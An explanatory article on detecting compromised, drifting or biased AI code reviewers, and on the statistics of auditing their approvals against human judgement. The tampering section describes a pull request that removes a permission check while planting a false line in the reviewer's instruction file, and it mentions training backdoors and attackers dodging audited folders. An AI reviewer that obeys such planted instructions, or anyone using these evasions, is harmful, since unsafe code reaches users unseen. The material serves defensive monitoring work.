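# Detecting a Compromised or Biased AI Code Reviewer

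## What a skewed AI code reviewer is and how one arises

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it is added. The reviewer looks for bugs, security holes and code that will be hard to maintain, and approves the change or asks for corrections. Language models now do a good part of this reading. By May 2026, Copilot, the AI assistant of the code-hosting site GitHub, had done more than 60 million reviews, after tenfold growth in under a year. More than one in five code reviews on the site involved an AI agent, according to the Japanese trade press article *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (@IT, 2026).

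A skewed AI code reviewer makes mistakes that lean in a consistent direction. It may, for instance, approve too many flawed changes to the login code or reject too many sound ones from newcomers, while most of its work looks normal. Someone may have tampered with it, an update may have changed it, or the skew may come from the training of the underlying model.

### The path of a pull request

A developer who wants to change a project on GitHub works on a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge that branch into the main one. The pull request has a title and a description. Automated tests run on the change, and reviewers read the differences between the old and new code, then comment, approve or request changes. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, an administrator can set conditions for merging, including a minimum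 number of approvals, approval from the owner of the affected code, passing tests, and a fresh approval if the code changes after the last one. By default, administrators are exempt from these conditions. GitHub can also merge a pull request automatically as soon as it meets them all.

Until 1 September 2026, Copilot could only comment on pull requests. Administrators can now let its approval count towards the required number, as GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains. The setting is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository (the store of one project's code and its history), and can limit it to certain file paths. Every Copilot review now also assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, but the assessment has no effect on merging unless approvals are switched on. If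 they are, Copilot's approval counts exactly as a teammate's would. A repository that requires one approval, accepts Copilot's and merges automatically can therefore merge a change that only its author has read, unless another rule prevents it. GitHub advises customers to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review.

Meta has gone further in its own codebase, where it merges some changes with no human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. A change written by a bot usually has to get through fixed rules, a machine-learned risk score and a language-model reviewer. The reviewer can accept a change automatically only if it places every part in a safe category, such as the removal of dead code, and reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. RADAR then merges the change after a delay during which a person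 can stop it. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720.

### The parts of an AI reviewer

An AI code reviewer is built around a language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. The reviewer also includes the model's instructions, the context it receives and the service that runs it. GitHub calls Copilot's reviewer a "carefully tuned mix of models, prompts, and system behaviors" and does not let customers choose the model.

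Context is everything the model is given besides its instructions: the changed lines, the description, other files in the repository, and sometimes notes from earlier reviews or entries from the team's issue tracker. It can reverse a finding. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes a case in which one reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. Copilot had reason to drop the warning because a file outside the pull request already handled missing products. Some context is also left out by design. Copilot skips log files, SVG images and the files that list a project's outside dependencies, so a bad dependency can enter through a file it never reviews.

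The hosting service decides which models run and what happens to their findings. Copilot's cheapest tier, Lite, runs four reviewers and publishes a comment only when enough of them report the same issue, so a bug that only one reviewer spots can go unreported to the customer. The most expensive tier, Max, runs eight reviewers across three models, and another checks and combines their findings. Copilot can switch to another model when the preferred one is unavailable, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). If the automation service that gathers context from the repository fails, the customer still gets a review, but a more limited one.

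Instructions come partly from the supplier and partly from files the customer keeps in the repository, and they can affect the reviewer's verdicts as well as its tone. A verdict combines an estimate of how likely the change is to be bad with a threshold at which the reviewer objects. If approving a bad change costs C_FA and rejecting a good one costs C_FR, the reviewer minimises expected cost by rejecting whenever the estimated probability reaches C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR). With equal costs the threshold is 50%, and if a wrong approval costs ten times as much as a wrong rejection, it drops to about 9%. The estimate should stay the same, since the code has not changed.

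Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested whether changing the stated costs and threshold also changes a reviewer's estimate of the probability of failure. They gave four AI reviewers patches to Python projects and altered only the lines of the prompt that stated the costs and the threshold. The estimates moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, with no common direction across the four reviewers. Much of this was noise, because estimates also differ between calls with an identical prompt. The movement beyond that noise was between 2 and 7 points, and for one reviewer it was too small to distinguish from zero. Still, the prompt clearly affected the estimate in some cases. When the prompt included the 9% threshold and a second model had found no problems with the patch, Mistral's model gave exactly 9% as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases,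 compared with none of 80 when the prompt omitted the number. A change to the instructions can therefore shift verdicts through the threshold, the estimate, or both, without any change to the model's weights.

### Misses, false flags and the base rate

A reviewer can make a mistake by approving a defective change (a miss) or flagging a sound one (a false flag). The miss rate is the share of defective changes it approves, and the false-flag rate is the share of sound changes it flags. The number of errors of each kind also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all changes that are defective.

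Take a team with 2,000 pull requests a month, of which 3% contain a serious defect. Its AI reviewer flags 80% of the defective changes and 10% of the sound ones. The figures are invented, but they make the arithmetic concrete:

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 12 (misses) | 48 | 60 |
| Sound | 1,746 | 194 (false flags) | 1,940 |
| Total | 1,758 | 242 | 2,000 |

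The miss rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%, and the false-flag rate is 194 out of 1,940, or 10%. Four out of five flags (194 of 242) fall on sound code because the base rate of flaws is low, so the 10% of sound code that is flagged far outnumbers the 80% of flawed code that is caught. A developer who finds that most flags are unfounded has learned little about the miss rate.

A catch rate of 80% is generous by current standards. Help Net Security's *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) describes GitHub's benchmark of 219 pull requests from open-source projects. At a budget of $3 per review, the best set-up with one model caught 61.3% of critical bugs, and two models together caught 66.2%. These rates count individual issues, whereas the table counts whole pull requests. They also depend on a list of known issues that GitHub compiled from human reviews, later code changes,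 analysis tools and AI models, so a bug that none of these sources found does not count towards the main catch rate.

### Random error and skew

Suppose 15 of the 60 defective changes in the table lack a permission check, the line of code that confirms a user is allowed to do what they request. If the reviewer misses defects at random, it will miss about 3 of these 15 and about 9 of the other 45. A skewed reviewer might instead miss 12 of the 15 and none of the 45. Every cell of the table and the overall miss rate of 20% stay the same, but a contributor who knows about the weakness can get a change without a permission check past the reviewer four times out of five.

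A second run of the same model may well catch what the first missed by chance, which is partly why GitHub has moved to several reviewers per change. But repetition doesn't remove a blind spot that the model has in every run.

An AI code reviewer is skewed between groups A and B if it flags code of the same true quality at different rates in the two groups. Formally, P(flag | quality, A) differs from P(flag | quality, B), where quality is either "defective" or "sound". The groups can be kinds of change, kinds of author, two ways of describing the same change, or two periods, such as this month and last.

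The condition about quality matters most because a reviewer can flag two teams' changes at different rates without being skewed. If a second team's changes are defective 10% of the time instead of 3%, the same reviewer, with the same error rates, flags 17% of that team's pull requests and 12.1% of the first team's. The gap of nearly five points comes entirely from the difference in defect rates. Meta's results need the same caution. Adams and colleagues report that developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes. But RADAR takes on changes that already look low-risk, so a lower rate would be likely even with a mediocre reviewer.

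Comparing wordings avoids this difficulty because the code can stay identical. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of AI judges of code, left two candidate programs unchanged but attached a long self-justifying note to one of them, or called it a refined version of the other. If the judge's preference consistently shifts towards the program with the added text, code quality cannot explain the shift.

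A skew can also affect everything a reviewer does. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired a correct and a buggy solution for each of more than 700 short programming tasks and asked models whether the code met the requirement. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs and rejected 184 correct ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, it accepted no buggy programs and rejected 451 correct ones. GPT-4o is old by 2026 standards and these rates will not carry over to newer models, but the shift toward rejection came entirely from the prompt, which is easy to change.

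### Tampering, drift and built-in bias

Tampering is a deliberate change to the model, its instructions or its service, made to alter verdicts. For example, Copilot reads its instruction files from the branch under review, which GitHub chose so that developers could try out new instructions before merging them. Suppose a contributor opens a pull request that removes a permission check and also adds a false sentence to the instructions, saying that the gateway handles permissions for this folder. The sentence would look legitimate, since GitHub suggests using such a file to explain which patterns in the code are intentional. If the pull request is merged, the sentence remains and affects later reviews too. An attacker with access to the model's training could instead plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern.

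Drift is a change in the reviewer's behaviour over time that nobody intended as a change in its standards. Customers of a hosted reviewer are exposed to it because the supplier keeps rebuilding the product. GitHub (2025) reports that an update in May 2025 made Copilot write 80% more comments per pull request. In March 2026 the whole reviewer moved to a new design, and most customers had nothing to set up, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026). In November the Balanced tier switched to three reviewer models and a fourth that combines their findings.

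GitHub meant these updates as improvements, and on average they may well have been. When it tried combining several runs in the Lite tier, for example, its estimate of the share of issues caught was 13.6% higher than with the single reviewer, and there were fewer minor suggestions. But a reviewer can catch more issues overall while missing more of one kind. Suppose the old reviewer objected to missing permission checks, only one of the three new models does, and the combining model discards objections that only one model raises. The new reviewer would then stop flagging missing permission checks, even though nobody intended that change.

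Built-in bias is a skew that the model acquired in training. A model that learned from projects which handle permissions in a central place might never have flagged a missing check in an individual file. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues, 2026) measured a case of bias. Men and women solved short programming tasks with AI help, and AI reviewers from several providers then reviewed their code. The reviewers approved women's code in 70.6% of reviews and men's in 62.9%, although the two groups' code passed unit tests at similar rates and scored similarly on automated quality measures. The gap was 2.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and 16.4 for the LLaMA models hosted by Groq.

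This was a pilot, and the evidence for bias is weaker than the headline gap suggests. The men and women wrote different programs, so a difference in quality that the tests did not measure could explain part of the gap. The more than one thousand reviews also covered only 97 submissions, and repeated reviews of one program are not independent observations. The variation between providers is harder to attribute to the code because they reviewed the same pool of submissions, but only Groq's gap was statistically significant on its own.

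In all three permission-check examples, the reviewer approved changes that lacked a check it should have asked for. The record of verdicts is the same whether the cause was a planted sentence, an update or an old blind spot. The history of the instruction files, the supplier's release dates or the same model's behaviour in an unrelated repository might help to identify the cause. However, timing can mislead. A built-in bias may seem to begin on a particular day because the team has only just started to submit the kind of change that exposes it, and a careful attacker could wait for a release so that the team blames the update. Identifying the cause matters because the remedies differ. A team can return to an older version after drift, but a built-in bias is probably in the older version too. Tampering calls for a search for whoever did it and what else they touched.

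### Why approval rates show so little

Many teams would look first at the share of pull requests that the reviewer flags or approves, since the service already records it. In the earlier example of a team with 2,000 pull requests a month, if the reviewer starts catching 60% of defective changes instead of 80%, it flags 36 of the 60 defective changes instead of 48. False flags stay at 194, so the total falls from 242 to 230, and the flagged share drops only from 12.1% to 11.5%.

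Chance alone produces larger changes than that. The standard error of a share p among n pull requests, which is the typical size of its random fluctuation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.121 × 0.879 / 2,000), or about 0.73 percentage points, while the fall is 0.6 points. The standard error of the difference between two separate months is larger, about 1 point. For the fall to reach two standard errors, a team that relied on this figure would have to compare roughly a year of verdicts before the change with a year after it, and the comparison would be valid only if nothing else had changed in that time. Yet the number of serious defects that the reviewer approves each month has doubled, from 12 to 24.

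The reason is visible in the formula for the flagged share. With base rate b, miss rate m and false-flag rate f, it is

b × (1 − m) + (1 − b) × f.

At a base rate of 3%, a ten-point rise in the miss rate lowers the flagged share by 0.3 points, while a ten-point rise in the false-flag rate raises it by 9.7 points, so the dashboard is about 32 times as sensitive to false flags as to misses. If the false-flag rate rose from 10% to 10.6% as the catch rate fell to 60%, the flagged share would stay at 12.1%.

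A reviewer that becomes too strict is easier to detect early. If it flagged 12% of sound changes instead of 10%, the flagged share would rise to 14%, well outside ordinary fluctuation, and developers would complain about the flags on their sound changes. They have no reason to complain about an approval. Only the verdicts on the month's 60 defective changes carry information about the miss rate, and the team does not know which changes those are.

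## How much a random sample of reviews can reveal

A team can audit an AI reviewer for missed defects by having people re-review a random sample of the changes it approved. If every approval has the same chance of selection, the share of defective changes in the sample will on average match the share among all approvals. In the earlier example of a team with 2,000 pull requests a month, the healthy reviewer catches 80% of defects and leaves 12 among its 1,758 approvals, or about 0.7%. A weakened reviewer catching only 60% leaves 24 among 1,770, or about 1.4%. To detect the weakening, the team has to distinguish between these two small shares.

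### What a clean audit rules out

Suppose the team audits 100 approvals and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all approvals is defective, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all sound is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean approvals, the limit is about 3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule for samples larger than 30 and urge surgeons to remember it when they have not yet had a disaster with a procedure.

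A 3% share would mean about 53 missed defects a month. Since the healthy reviewer catches 48, a reviewer at that limit would catch fewer than half of the defects. A clean audit of 100 also does little to distinguish the two reviewers in the example, because it happens about half the time with the healthy one and about a quarter of the time with the weakened one.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule of three to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In one of their examples, a dye used in medical scans causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new dye has a reaction. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could still be as high as 1.8%, or 12 times that of the old one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that this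 limit ignores what doctors already know about such dyes. If doctors start by believing that the new dye is probably about as safe as the old one, the same 167 patients give an upper limit of 0.11%.

A team with years of good audit results could use them in the same way and get a limit well below 3%. But those results come from before any tampering or update, and the team is auditing to find out whether they still hold. The rule of three is safer here because it relies only on the new sample.

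Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating the limit as an estimate. A screening programme had tested about 13,000 newborns without a false positive when one author's daughter tested positive for a rare disorder. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the team's best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious limit made the danger look smaller. Similarly, a limit of 3% after a clean audit is not evidence that the code reviewer misses half of all defects.

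### Telling a weakened reviewer from a healthy one

To choose a sample size, the team has to decide how often it can tolerate a wrong answer. Say it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the reviewer is healthy, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm when the reviewer has weakened. It tests only for an increase in missed defects, which makes the test one-sided. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the formula:

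N = [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the healthy share of 0.7% and p₁ the weakened share of 1.4%. The values z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The calculation runs as follows:

1. For the healthy reviewer, 1.645 × √(0.007 × 0.993) = 0.137.
2. For the weakened reviewer, 0.842 × √(0.014 × 0.986) = 0.099.
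3. The sum is 0.236, and dividing it by the difference of 0.007 gives 33.7.
4. The square of 33.7 is about 1,140.

The formula approximates whole-number counts with a smooth curve. NIST's correction for this adds 1/0.007, or 143, which brings the total to about 1,280. Counting the possible outcomes directly gives about 1,200. In a sample of 1,200, the team should expect 8.4 defects from the healthy reviewer and 16.8 from the weakened one. If the team raises the alarm at 14 or more, the chance of a false alarm is just under 5% and the chance of noticing the weakening is about 79%.

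An audit of 1,200 approvals covers two-thirds of the month's total. At 20 minutes each it would take 400 hours.

The sample has to be so large because missed defects are rare. In NIST's own example, the share of defective items on a production line rises from 10% to 20%, and 102 items are enough even for a 90% chance of detecting the rise. With the settings used here, the number needed to detect a doubling is roughly 8 divided by the starting share, so a team whose approvals contain more defects needs fewer audits. At Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, about 5% of the changes that went into production led to incidents requiring a formal internal review, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). If 5% of approvals were defective and the share doubled, detecting the change would take only about 150 audits.

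The figure of 1,200 also depends on other optimistic assumptions. The calculation assumes the healthy share is known. If the team has to estimate it from an audit as well, it needs about 2,600 approvals from before the suspected change and another 2,600 from after it. If the team repeats the test monthly at the 5% level, a healthy reviewer has a 46% chance of triggering at least one false alarm within a year.

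The auditors also have to recognise the defects, and US tax audits show how much this can matter. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the IRS, the US tax authority, adjusts its estimates for errors that its examiners overlook. The adjustment raised the estimate of individuals' unreported income by about 92%. IRS officials said it was unclear whether the adjustment was too large or too small. It may miss errors that every examiner overlooks. If code auditors recognise only half of the defects in the code they audit, the two shares they observe shrink to 0.35% and 0.7%, and telling them apart takes about 2,300 audits.

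### When people check only the flags

Developers have to deal with the reviewer's flags anyway, so the easiest audit is to record what they find. This can't measure the share of defects that the reviewer catches. In the example, developers would find 48 real defects among the 242 flags. The catch rate is 48 / (48 + x), where x is the number of defects among the approvals. Nobody has checked the approvals, so the rate could be 100%, 80% or 30%.

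Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented cancer screening of 500 people. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people with a biopsy, the scan seems to have caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But 5 cancers in 40 biopsies suggest about 50 cancers among all 400 people with a normal scan. The same scaling gives about 67 cancers among the 100 with an abnormal scan, so the corrected catch rate is about 67 of 117, or 57%.

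The code team can make the same correction if it audits a known share of approvals at random. Suppose it checks every flag and one approval in six, and the sample happens to be perfectly representative:

| | Flags, all checked | Approvals, one in six checked | Approvals, multiplied by six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 48 | 2 | 12 |
| Sound | 194 | 291 | 1,746 |

If the team pools the changes it has checked without weighting them, the reviewer appears to catch 48 of 50 defects (96%) and to flag 194 of 485 sound changes (40%). Both rates are much too high. Multiplying the audited approvals by six gives the true catch rate of 80% and false-flag rate of 10%.

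However, the corrected catch rate depends on just two missed defects. If the sample had contained only one of the 12, the estimate would have been 89%, and with three it would have been 73%. A random sample of 293 approvals has an 11% chance of containing none, which would give an estimate of 100%. Cronin and Vickers found this problem in published research. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected catch rate of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. Researchers often measure uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their data, but this doesn't work when the data contain no missed cases, because the resamples won't contain any either.

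Multiplying by six is valid because the team picked the approvals at random. If developers recheck only the approvals that worry them, those will probably contain more defects than the rest, and the correction will exaggerate the miss rate. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes the same problem with medical tests. When the decision to check a result depends on more than the result itself, even the estimated share of positive or negative results that are correct can be biased. A team can address this by recording what the decision depended on and applying the correction within each group, as *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* does with patients' scans and clinical information. For example, a team that audits half of the approved changes to the login code and a tenth of the others would count each audited login change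 twice and each other audited change ten times.

### A rare, targeted skew

A general weakening at least leaves a dozen extra defects to find. Suppose instead that someone has tampered with the reviewer so that it waves through one particular kind of change, and that only two of the month's 2,000 pull requests are of that kind. The chance that 100 randomly chosen pull requests include at least one of the two is

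1 − (1,900/2,000) × (1,899/1,999) ≈ 9.8%

The team would have to audit about 590 pull requests for a 50% chance of drawing at least one bad one, and about 1,550 for a 95% chance. The chance depends on the share of pull requests audited, so a company with 20,000 pull requests and the same two bad ones would have only a 1% chance with 100 audits. If two bad pull requests arrive every month and the team audits 100 each time, it has a 71% chance of drawing at least one within a year, by the end of which 24 will have gone through.

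Finding one missed defect in the sample doesn't reveal the skew, because a healthy reviewer also misses a defect in about one of every 150 approvals. The kind of defect can be more informative than the number, as with the earlier reviewer that misses 12 of 15 absent permission checks and no other defects. If errors were random, two missed defects would both be absent permission checks only about 5% of the time. Finding such a pair is a reason to look at more permission changes, but it isn't proof, since two defects nearly always have something in common and the auditor noticed the pattern only afterwards.

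### Choosing what to audit

An auditor who suspects that problems are concentrated in one area can sample that area more heavily. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the pull requests into groups and draws a random sample from each. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 pull requests touch the login code, and the auditor uses 50 of the 100 audits on them and 50 on the other 1,900. If both affected pull requests are in the login code, the chance of drawing at least one rises from 10% to 75%. If both are elsewhere, it falls to 5%.

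*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a comparison of sampling methods on language models for code, distinguishes finding many failures from estimating how common they are. To estimate the failure rate, the auditor has to weight each stratum by its size. If the auditor finds three wrong approvals in the 50 login audits and none in the other 50, the raw rate is 3%, but the weighted estimate is (100/2,000) × (3/50) + (1,900/2,000) × (0/50), or 0.3%.

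Dividing reviews into groups before sampling helps more with finding bad reviews than with estimating how common they are. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) grouped the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, by how confident the model was. With 200 human checks divided among the groups in proportion to their size, the estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for an ordinary random sample of 200. Checking the same number of answers from every group was worse than not grouping at all. That estimate was off by 4.56 points because too many checks went to small groups. Neyman allocation, the theoretical ideal, gives more checks to groups that are large or in which errors vary most. It reduced the figure to 2.41 points, but an auditor would need to know how much the errors vary in each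 group before checking them. A calculation in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) likewise shows that sampling two groups at different rates reduces the number of human reviews needed by at most 12.9%, even when an AI judge predicts human ratings well in one group and poorly in the other.

Risk-weighted sampling can gain much more when errors are rare. The auditor gives each change a risk score, and changes with higher scores are more likely to be selected. To keep the estimate unbiased, the auditor weights each result in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined risk weights with strata to monitor a model that reads handwritten digits and gets about 1% of them wrong, close to the 0.7% in the code example. With 100 checks, the combined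 method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling, so a random sample would need around 900 checks to match its precision.

Adams and colleagues give an example in which a threshold on Meta's risk score flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If missed defects were equally concentrated, about 4% of the riskiest tenth of the example team's approvals would have defects with the healthy reviewer, and 8% with the weakened one. It would then take about 190 audits to tell the two reviewers apart, instead of 1,200.

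That saving depends on the new misses appearing among the approvals that the score rates as risky. If the weakened reviewer's extra misses all fell in the other nine-tenths of approvals, an audit of the riskiest tenth would find nothing unusual, however long it ran. Poor scores can also make the estimate worse than using no scores. On a breast cancer dataset, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro found that risk weights alone were 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling. Adding strata raised this to 1.65. Their scores came from the monitored model's own uncertainty, which would be a poor guide to a code reviewer's blind spots, since a reviewer may have high confidence when it approves a change with a missing permission check. An attacker who knows which folders the auditors favour can also work in a different one.

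Even an auditor with well-founded suspicions should not follow them too closely, as Press (2009) showed for security screening in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*. Imagine a codebase with 100 folders and a reviewer with a blind spot in one of them. The auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the login folder and divides the other 50% evenly among the remaining 99. Each audit checks a recent change in a randomly picked folder, and the same folder can be picked again. If the auditor samples folders in proportion to these probabilities, the login folder gets half of the audits. Reaching the blind spot then takes 2 audits on average if it is in the login folder and 198 if it is elsewhere. The overall average is 100, the same as when every folder is equally likely to be picked. Press proved that the best rule is to sample each folder in proportion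 to the square root of its probability. The login folder then gets about 9% of the audits, and the average falls to 60.

Keeping part of the audit random gives every change some chance of selection. Weighting can correct for a low chance but not for a chance of zero, because a change that nobody could have picked contributes nothing to the estimate. The IRS has divided its research audits this way. For the 2021 tax year, it drew 1,500 returns by a method that gave every return a chance of selection, and another 2,500 from those likely to lead to a large tax adjustment. When a pandemic backlog forced it to shrink the programme for 2020, it dropped the high-risk audits and kept the 1,500. If a code team reserves 50 of its 100 monthly audits for a random draw from all pull requests, it has only a 5% chance each month of including at least one of two affected changes. Over a year, the chance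 grows to 46%, wherever the affected changes are in the code.

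## Checking verdicts against human judgement and planted defects

In the audits described so far, people re-review changes they know the AI reviewer has approved, and that knowledge can make them less likely to find a problem. A team can instead have people and the AI reviewer judge the same pull requests independently, then compare the verdicts. The team can also test the AI reviewer on changes with a known flaw, where the right verdict does not depend on anyone's judgement.

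### Why people should judge first

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review short Java and Python programs containing 48 planted flaws. The developers did some reviews from scratch and started others from a ChatGPT review, which on average already listed 42% of the planted flaws. They found a median of 50% of the flaws either way. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review mostly commented on the lines it pointed to and found hardly any planted flaws beyond those it listed. In one program, ChatGPT missed that a number converter used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

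If auditors look less hard at code because they have seen the AI reviewer approve it, some of the reviewer's misses will go uncounted. AI reviewers have improved a great deal since 2024, but that may give auditors more reason to rely on them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 46% of developers worried that over-reliance on AI makes reviews shallower.

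Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's score can rise when the human judges have seen its suggestions, although their task was labelling text. Crowdworkers assigned themes to excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines. The researchers scored GPT-4's labels against the workers' majority choices using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. Crowdworkers on a subjective task may be easier to sway than developers reading their own code, but the participants in Tufano and colleagues' study were professional developers, and they followed the AI too.

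METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a set-up that a team could copy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put pull requests into private copies of their repositories, where the projects' maintainers reviewed them without knowing whether a person or an AI had written the code. A team could use private copies to hide the AI reviewer's comments from its auditors. Once an auditor has recorded a verdict, the team can safely show them the AI's review and ask whether it changes their mind. Their answer can reveal human mistakes, but the comparison should use only the original verdict.

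### Agreement and the direction of disagreements

Suppose a team checks two AI reviewers, A and B. For each, people judge 200 randomly chosen changes without seeing the AI's verdicts:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| AI and human both flag | 12 | 12 |
| Only the AI flags | 12 | 3 |
| Only the human flags | 12 | 21 |
| Neither flags | 164 | 164 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

Percentage agreement is the share of changes on which the two verdicts match. For both reviewers, it is (12 + 164) / 200, or 88%. Most changes get approved, so a reviewer that approved everything would also have high agreement. In A's sample, it would match the human on all but the 24 changes the human flagged, which is 176 / 200, or also 88%.

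Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each flagged changes at their usual rate without regard to the code. A and the human each flag 12% of changes, so by chance they would both flag 0.12 × 0.12 of them and both approve 0.88 × 0.88, which adds up to 78.9%. Their observed agreement is 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or 0.43. B flags 7.5% and the human flags 16.5%, which gives a chance agreement of 78.5% and a kappa of 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the reviewer that approves everything gets 0.

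So neither measure separates A from B, and yet B approves 21 changes that a person would have flagged and flags only 3 that a person would have approved. McNemar's test looks at this imbalance. It leaves out the changes on which the two agree and treats each disagreement as a coin toss, since a disagreement should be equally likely to go either way if the AI and the human flag at the same underlying rate. The chance that 24 tosses split 3 to 21 or more unevenly, in either direction, is

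2 × (1 + 24 + 276 + 2,024) / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.0003

where the numbers in brackets count the ways of getting 0, 1, 2 and 3 heads. For A, the split of 12 to 12 is as even as possible, and the p-value is 1. Only B's disagreements show a skew relative to the human verdicts.

Reporting all three measures together is easy. *Change2Task* (2026) does so for a different comparison, in which AI agents attempted original and modernised versions of coding tasks. The outcomes matched in 89.7% of 3,600 pairs, with a kappa of 0.787. The agents solved only the original in 186 pairs and only the modernised version in another 186, so there was no sign that either version was easier.

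Disagreements can split evenly overall because two opposite skews cancel out. If the 12 changes that only the human flagged in A's sample were all in the login code, and the 12 that only A flagged were all elsewhere, A would be too lenient on the login code and too strict elsewhere. The team would see this only by testing the login code separately, where a split of 12 to 0 has a p-value of 0.0005. A group with fewer than six disagreements can't produce a p-value below 5%, even if they all go in the same direction, and a team that tests twenty groups should expect some false alarms.

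The example also shows how the measurements can mislead when people see the AI's verdict first. Suppose the human auditors, influenced by B's approvals, had dropped 11 of the 21 flags that only they raised. B would look better on every measure even though its verdicts were the same. Agreement would rise to 93.5% and kappa to 0.61, while the p-value for the remaining split of 3 to 10 would be 0.09.

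This comparison needs far fewer changes than an audit for missed defects because people flag many things besides serious defects. With a base rate of 3%, 200 changes contain only about six serious defects. The test can show that B is generally more lenient than people, but it gives little evidence about whether B misses the worst bugs.

### Correcting many AI verdicts with a few human ones

A team usually has thousands of AI verdicts and a few hundred human ones. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. It takes the average AI verdict across all changes and corrects it by the average difference between human and AI verdicts in a random sample.

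Say reviewer B flagged 160 of the month's 2,000 pull requests, or 8%. In the random sample of 200, the human flagged 16.5% and B flagged 7.5%, a gap of 9 points. Adding that gap to B's 8% gives a corrected estimate of 17% for the share that people would have flagged if they had reviewed all 2,000. The standard error is about 2.4 points, so plausible values range from roughly 12% to 22%.

That is only slightly better than ignoring the AI. The 200 human verdicts alone give an estimate of 16.5% with a standard error of 2.6 points. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much the AI verdicts are worth:

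effective sample = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human verdicts, N is the total number of changes and ρ is the correlation between the human and AI verdicts. The formula applies to a refined version of the method, which gives the AI verdicts less weight when they correlate weakly with the human ones. For B, ρ² is about 0.24, so the 200 human verdicts are worth about 255. If ρ² were 0.4, they would be worth about 310.

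Arawjo ran simulations of the method and recommends it when ρ² is at least 0.4, or a kappa of about 0.6 for verdicts with two options. At a ρ² of 0.2, or a kappa of about 0.43, there is hardly any gain. B is only just above that. Arawjo also advises at least 30 human verdicts per group, and the paper's software, evalstats, does not apply the correction with fewer than 15. The human sample has to be random, and nobody may have used it to improve the AI reviewer. If a team rewrites the reviewer's instructions after reading the disagreements, it needs a new sample.

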